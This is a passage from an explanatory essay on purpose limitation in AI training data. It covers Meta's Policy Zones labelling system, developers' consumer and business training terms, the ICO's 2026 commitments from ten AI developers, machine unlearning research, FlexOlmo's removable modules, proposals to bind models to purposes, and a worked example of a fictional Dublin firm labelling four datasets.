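The third step matters most for AI, because developers mix many sources. Suppose a company may use delivery records for spam detection and performance monitoring, and billing records for performance monitoring and fraud detection. If it combines them, it may use the result only for performance monitoring. If it then adds a mailing list that it may use only for marketing, no permitted purpose remains, and it has to remove the list to use the other two together.

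The fifth step treats a model as a product of its data, much as the National Institutes of Health did when it classified models trained on controlled genomic data as derivatives. So within the systems that Policy Zones covers, a spam filter built from Messenger records can't be used unnoticed as the basis for an advertising model.

Meta introduces the checks in stages, because blocking a data flow may break a product that depends on it. Its tools first simulate a new label and show the engineer which existing jobs would fail. The system then logs violations without blocking them while engineers fix each one, and starts blocking afterward. For a complicated rule, this work can take hundreds or thousands of engineers. By 2025 the system controlled access to millions of data sets and checked tens of millions of data flows a day.

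### Where labels fail

Labels work best on data that arrive through code an engineer can edit. For data a company already holds, it has to find everything the rule covers, which Meta does by inspecting code and running a machine-learning classifier. A classifier can recognise a phone number, but it can't recover what the company told people when it collected the number. A photo posted on Facebook in 2012 and one posted in 2025 may look identical, although only the person who posted in 2025 had heard about AI training. To tell the photos apart, a company needs the upload date and the version of the terms that applied, and if it never recorded these, labelling the photos later won't recover them.

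When developers get data from someone else, their labels for its permitted purpose depend on what the supplier discloses. The Data Provenance Initiative's audit found that popular hosting sites often omit even the licence. Clarifai received OkCupid's photos without any agreement, so even a careful engineer there would have had no permitted purpose to record.

Some code also makes it hard to track where data goes. Most jobs in Meta's data warehouse use SQL, a query language in which the inputs and outputs are explicit. But programs in general-purpose languages can do almost anything with the data they read, and for some of these programs Meta has gone back to storing the data separately. Meta also runs two versions of Policy Zones, one for the warehouse and one for services such as its web servers. A process "eventually" copies restrictions from one to the other, so a new restriction may apply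 in one system before the other.

The opposite problem is label creep, in which restrictions spread to data that no longer need them. A table containing only the total number of messages sent each day would inherit the label of the records used to compute it, and so would every report based on the table. Engineers can therefore ask for reclassification, which removes a label after, for example, a mathematical transformation that hides individuals or a review by experts. They can also override the labels that the system infers for a training job. Meta has separate rules to control reclassification, but a team in a hurry to train a model would look to these exceptions to get around the restrictions, so the reviewers matter as much as the software.

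*Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep and consistent labelling across systems among the main design problems. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), subtitled "What We Tried That Didn't Work", is a retrospective on early versions of the system. Waye and Marsala both work on the system at Meta. Their openness is useful to other developers, but almost all the public evidence on how well the system works comes from Meta, which built it.

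The most serious limit of Policy Zones is that the company writes the rules. If Meta's lawyers listed AI training among the permitted purposes for public posts, the software would work as designed and allow a post from 2012 into Llama's training data. That would not settle the compatibility question that the Cologne court left open. Still, a regulator can inspect the central file of permitted purposes, and its rules are much harder to write vaguely than a privacy notice because a computer must apply them.

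### Business customers and everyone else

The purposes on a label should come from the terms the customer accepted, which at the big AI developers generally differ for businesses and consumers. Business terms normally rule out training on the customer's data unless the customer agrees, while consumer terms usually allow it unless the user switches it off.

Bargaining power explains much of the difference between how developers treat business and consumer data, since companies often have legal departments that can object to training and consumers rarely do. In Europe, the GDPR also explains much of it. When a company uses an AI service to handle its own customers' data, the company is normally the controller and the AI developer is its processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. A processor that trains its own models on the data for its own ends becomes a controller for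 that use, and then needs its own legal basis and a compatible purpose. Few corporate customers would accept the legal risk of allowing this.

Anthropic moved its consumer service towards the usual arrangement in 2025. Until then, it had generally not trained Claude on consumers' chats unless they gave permission, for instance by sending feedback. In August it announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. Users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude, and the pop-up window had the switch to allow training on by default. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

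This was fairer than what Twitch did a year later, because users saw the question and old chats stayed out of the training data unless the user resumed them. But resuming one can add messages written under the earlier promise to the training data, and a person who reopens a chat to check a recipe is unlikely to think of that. The switch also has the same weakness as Twitch's default.

| Developer | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
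|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from autumn 2025 | Trains on new and resumed chats if the setting is on | No training by default under its commercial terms, including for its API, the interface through which other programs use Claude |
| OpenAI, as of 2025 | Trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns this off | No training by default for its business and education plans or, since March 2023, its API |
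| Google, as of 2025 | Can use Gemini chats to improve its models while the activity setting is on; keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | No training of general models on Workspace customers' content without permission |
| GitHub, from April 2026 | Trains on individual subscribers' exchanges with Copilot unless they opt out | No training on exchanges under the Business and Enterprise plans |

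Whether data can be used for training depends on the account it is submitted through, not on how sensitive it is. An accountant who pastes a client's tax return into a personal ChatGPT account puts it under the consumer terms, and the client has no say. Similarly, Google may use prompts sent to the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not prompts sent to the paid tier. If a start-up's software sent the tax return to Gemini, its use as training data could therefore depend on which tier the start-up used.

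Companies have backed down when customers noticed unwelcome changes. In August 2023 users of the video-meeting service Zoom found that its terms reserved broad rights to use their content for machine learning, and within days Zoom promised not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats. In July 2025 the file-transfer company WeTransfer removed a clause about improving machine-learning models shortly before it was due to take effect. Both companies, like Adobe, had customers who could easily leave.

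Users have to search many pages to learn what they can control. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) collected the policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. They grouped the controls into 32 candidate types and found one that their draft classification had missed, which was control over whether employees may read a user's data. The study recorded the controls that companies document but did not test whether they work. Kochar and colleagues also note that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". If a company counts most uses of data as improving services, a setting can be easy to find and still not affect those uses.

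### What ten developers promised the UK regulator

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose eleven companies in 2025 for their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

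The changes AI firms have pledged include clearer information about how they use people's data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher checks on safeguards. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO expects every developer that trains on personal data to have a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, give people a way to use their rights, and have evidence that its safeguards materially reduce risk. The ICO says it is monitoring progress, and it can put some pressure on companies that fall behind. Its earlier interventions with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta included stopping some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations (ICO, 2026).

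Purpose limitation is missing from that list, although it was one of the five subjects of the consultation on generative AI that the ICO completed in December 2024. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the subjects of the October expectations as transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data. A developer could meet all four demands in Poireault's list and still be training on data that people gave it for another purpose. The omission may be temporary, because the law firm Slaughter and May reported early in 2026 that the ICO had committed to producing new guidance on purpose limitation.

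The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. One difficulty, Jameson explains, is that broad collection is bound to pick up some sensitive data, such as facts about people's health or politics, but no exception in Article 9 fits model development neatly. In draft guidelines on web scraping, the European Data Protection Board proposes that such data may be exempt from Article 9's ban, case by case, if four conditions hold. The processing must resemble that of a search engine, the collection must be unintentional, it must have been genuinely difficult to tell in advance that the data would be collected, and the controller must take measures to stop the data from spreading.

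This moves the EU regulators partway towards the position of the Cologne court, which drew on the same line of search-engine cases. The conditions fit a scraper that crawls millions of unknown sites better than a company training on its own archive. Meta has held its users' posts for years and can examine them, so it would find it harder to show that it could not have known what they contained.

### Removing data after training

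If a label was wrong or a person withdraws permission, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data. Courts and regulators can order a company to delete a model, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum. A company acting on its own will rarely scrap a large model over one user's data, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove part of what a model has learned.

Machine unlearning usually means training a finished model a little more to try to make it behave as though it had never seen certain passages. The developer trains it on those passages, adjusting its parameters so that the passages become less probable, and also trains it on ordinary text so that it doesn't lose its general ability.

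Tests have mostly shown that unlearning methods hide information more than they remove it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined models after quantization, a routine step in which developers store each parameter with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general ability kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization. These methods move each parameter only slightly to protect the rest of the model, and rounding often gives the parameter the same value it would have had without unlearning. Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2025) trained a model further on ten unrelated examples and restored most of the dangerous knowledge that one leading method had suppressed.

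Unlearning can also expose the person it is meant to protect. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books in a benchmark called MUSE. Most stopped the model from reciting the text, but only one avoided a severe privacy leak. With the others, an attacker could tell from the model's unusual responses that a passage had been in the training data. If the passage was a patient's record in a study of HIV, revealing that it had been in the training data would be enough to harm the patient.

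These results matter most for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can control whether anyone quantizes or retrains it, and can filter its outputs. Suppressing a passage may then be enough to stop strangers from seeing it, as the Council's draft of the Digital Omnibus would require when erasure is impossible. But suppression does not restore the purpose limit. A model that learned to predict strokes from a hospital's records can still predict them when a filter blocks patients' names.

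A developer can make removal easier by planning for it before training. FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in July 2025, keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model.

1. The developer trains a base model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own data and its own computers. It sends back the module and keeps the data.
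3. The developer combines the modules with the base. When someone uses the model, a component called a router decides which modules should handle each piece of text.
4. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes its module. The others continue to work without retraining.

The institute tested this with seven collections standing in for private data. The combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public part alone, so the private data was still useful despite the separation. Owners could also allow their module for one use and refuse it for another, which is similar to putting a purpose label on part of the model.

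The design suits a publisher or a hospital better than an individual, because all the patients in a hospital's data share one module, and removing one patient means retraining it. A module can also memorise its data like any other model. If a developer publishes a module and later withdraws it, the copies that other people have downloaded remain.

### Binding the model to a purpose

All these methods start from the data, but Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), propose that the law also limit the purposes of the trained model. Before training, a developer would have to set a purpose for the model that is consistent with the one for which people gave the data. The same limit would bind anyone who later used the model or received a copy.

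Their proposal addresses a gap in the GDPR. Suppose psychiatric patients let a clinic record their voices to improve the diagnosis of depression. The clinic trains a model on the recordings, and experts confirm that nobody could extract any patient's data from it. The model may then count as anonymous, in which case purpose limitation would no longer apply to it. An employer that obtained the model could run it on recordings of job interviews. The GDPR would cover the applicants' recordings, but it wouldn't restrict the model to the purpose the patients agreed to, even though the employer's tool couldn't exist without the patients' recordings.

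The harm falls on applicants who gave the clinic no data, and it resembles the harm to the Havasupai who never gave blood. Neither individual consent nor anonymisation addresses this harm. A rule attached to the model would address it when the clinic hands the model over. The rule would also have helped with Foresight, because the Covid limit on the GP records would clearly have applied to each prediction as well as to the training run.

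General-purpose models are the hardest case because their developers can't list every use in advance. If "a general assistant" counted as a purpose, the rule would restrict little. If it didn't, developers could not train such models on personal data. Supporters of the rule might accept that outcome, but it would need a much wider political decision than a change to data protection law.

The rule could also block uses that the people who gave the data would welcome. For example, a model trained to detect one eye disease may turn out to detect another. An exception for compatible purposes would allow many such uses, but it would also bring in the uncertainty of Article 6(4). Defenders of the existing law can add that banning harmful uses directly would be simpler, since screening job applicants for depression is wrong whatever data the model learned from. This argument holds for the worst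 uses, which legislators can name in advance, but it is less convincing for the many otherwise lawful uses that a particular group of patients refused.

Enforcement would be difficult once a model leaves its developer. Its parameters show little about where it came from, and an employer could adapt the clinic's model until it looked like the employer's own. Purpose limits on models are already practical within one company, since Meta's system labels models as well as tables. Between companies, a contract could pass the limit on, as the NIH agreement does, but it would bind only those who sign it, so a statutory rule would be most valuable there.

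### Four data sets in one firm

A fictional Dublin firm hosts instructional videos for other businesses. It wants to train a model to help its staff answer customers' questions, and its sales team hopes to sell the model later as an assistant. The firm has support tickets going back to 2017, its customers' videos, a licensed database of technical manuals, and recordings from a university study in which volunteers talked aloud while learning new software.

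The firm should begin by writing down what the model is for, who will use it and whether the parameters will ever leave the firm. Drafting replies for staff and selling an assistant are different purposes, and the terms of each of the four data sets may allow one but not the other.

The tickets are closest to the planned use, but they contain names, complaints and sometimes passwords. Richard Nevinson's team at the ICO warned in October that attackers could extract such credentials from a model, as Poireault reports.

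- Did the person write to the firm directly, or did a business customer pass on data about its own users? In the second case the firm is probably a processor and needs that customer's agreement.
- What did the privacy notice in force on the date of the ticket tell people?
- Is drafting replies compatible with answering the original question, under the five factors of Article 6(4)? Would a product for sale also be?
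- Which legal basis will the firm use, and how will it tell people and honour objections before training starts?
- Can software remove passwords, health details and the names of third parties, and has anyone checked a sample by hand?

For the videos, the firm needs to examine the licence and the people on screen separately.

- Which version of the terms did the customer accept, and does "improve the service" reasonably include this model?
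- Has the customer deleted the video or closed the account?
- Did the firm ever promise not to weaken protection for material it already held?
- Who appears or speaks in the video, what did they expect, and how can they object?
- Will the model identify people by face or voice? If so, the firm needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis.

The database contract may predate generative AI. The firm should ask whether the licence mentions training, retrieval or neither, whether the assistant would compete with the publisher, and what must happen to a trained model when the contract ends. If the answers are unclear, buying training rights now is much cheaper than arguing about the meaning of "internal" in court.

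The recordings need the consent form and not only the university's covering letter.

- Did the volunteers agree to this study, to a range of future research, or to commercial product development?
- Does the university's agreement allow a company to train on the recordings, and to keep the model after the project ends?
- Can anyone with the university's key, or anyone who recognises a voice, still identify the volunteers?
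- Is the firm doing research that outsiders could verify, or building a product? If it is building a product, it shouldn't rely on the research exception.
- Does a review board have to approve the change, and can the university contact the volunteers again?

Suppose the answers are typical: a general privacy notice, a licence to "provide and improve" the service, a contract for internal business use, and consent to research on how people learn software. The firm could then label the data roughly as follows.

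| Data set | Drafting replies for its own staff | Selling an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Probably allowed after notice, objections and cleaning; tickets from business customers' users need those customers' agreement | Doubtful without new permission |
| Hosted videos | Arguable under the licence; people in the videos need separate protection | New permission from customers, and a separate answer for the people shown |
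| Licensed manuals | Arguable, so the firm should ask the publisher | Probably outside the licence |
| University recordings | Not allowed without new consent | Not allowed without new consent |

The firm would not be permitted to use a model trained on all four datasets for either job. It has a reasonable case for the staff tool if it leaves out the university recordings and gets the publisher's written agreement. If the sales team still wants a product, the firm should train a separate model on data whose owners and subjects have agreed to that use, because a product adapted from the staff tool would still be based on the tickets and manuals. The firm could also train a separate module on the manuals, using FlexOlmo's approach, and remove that module when the licence expires.
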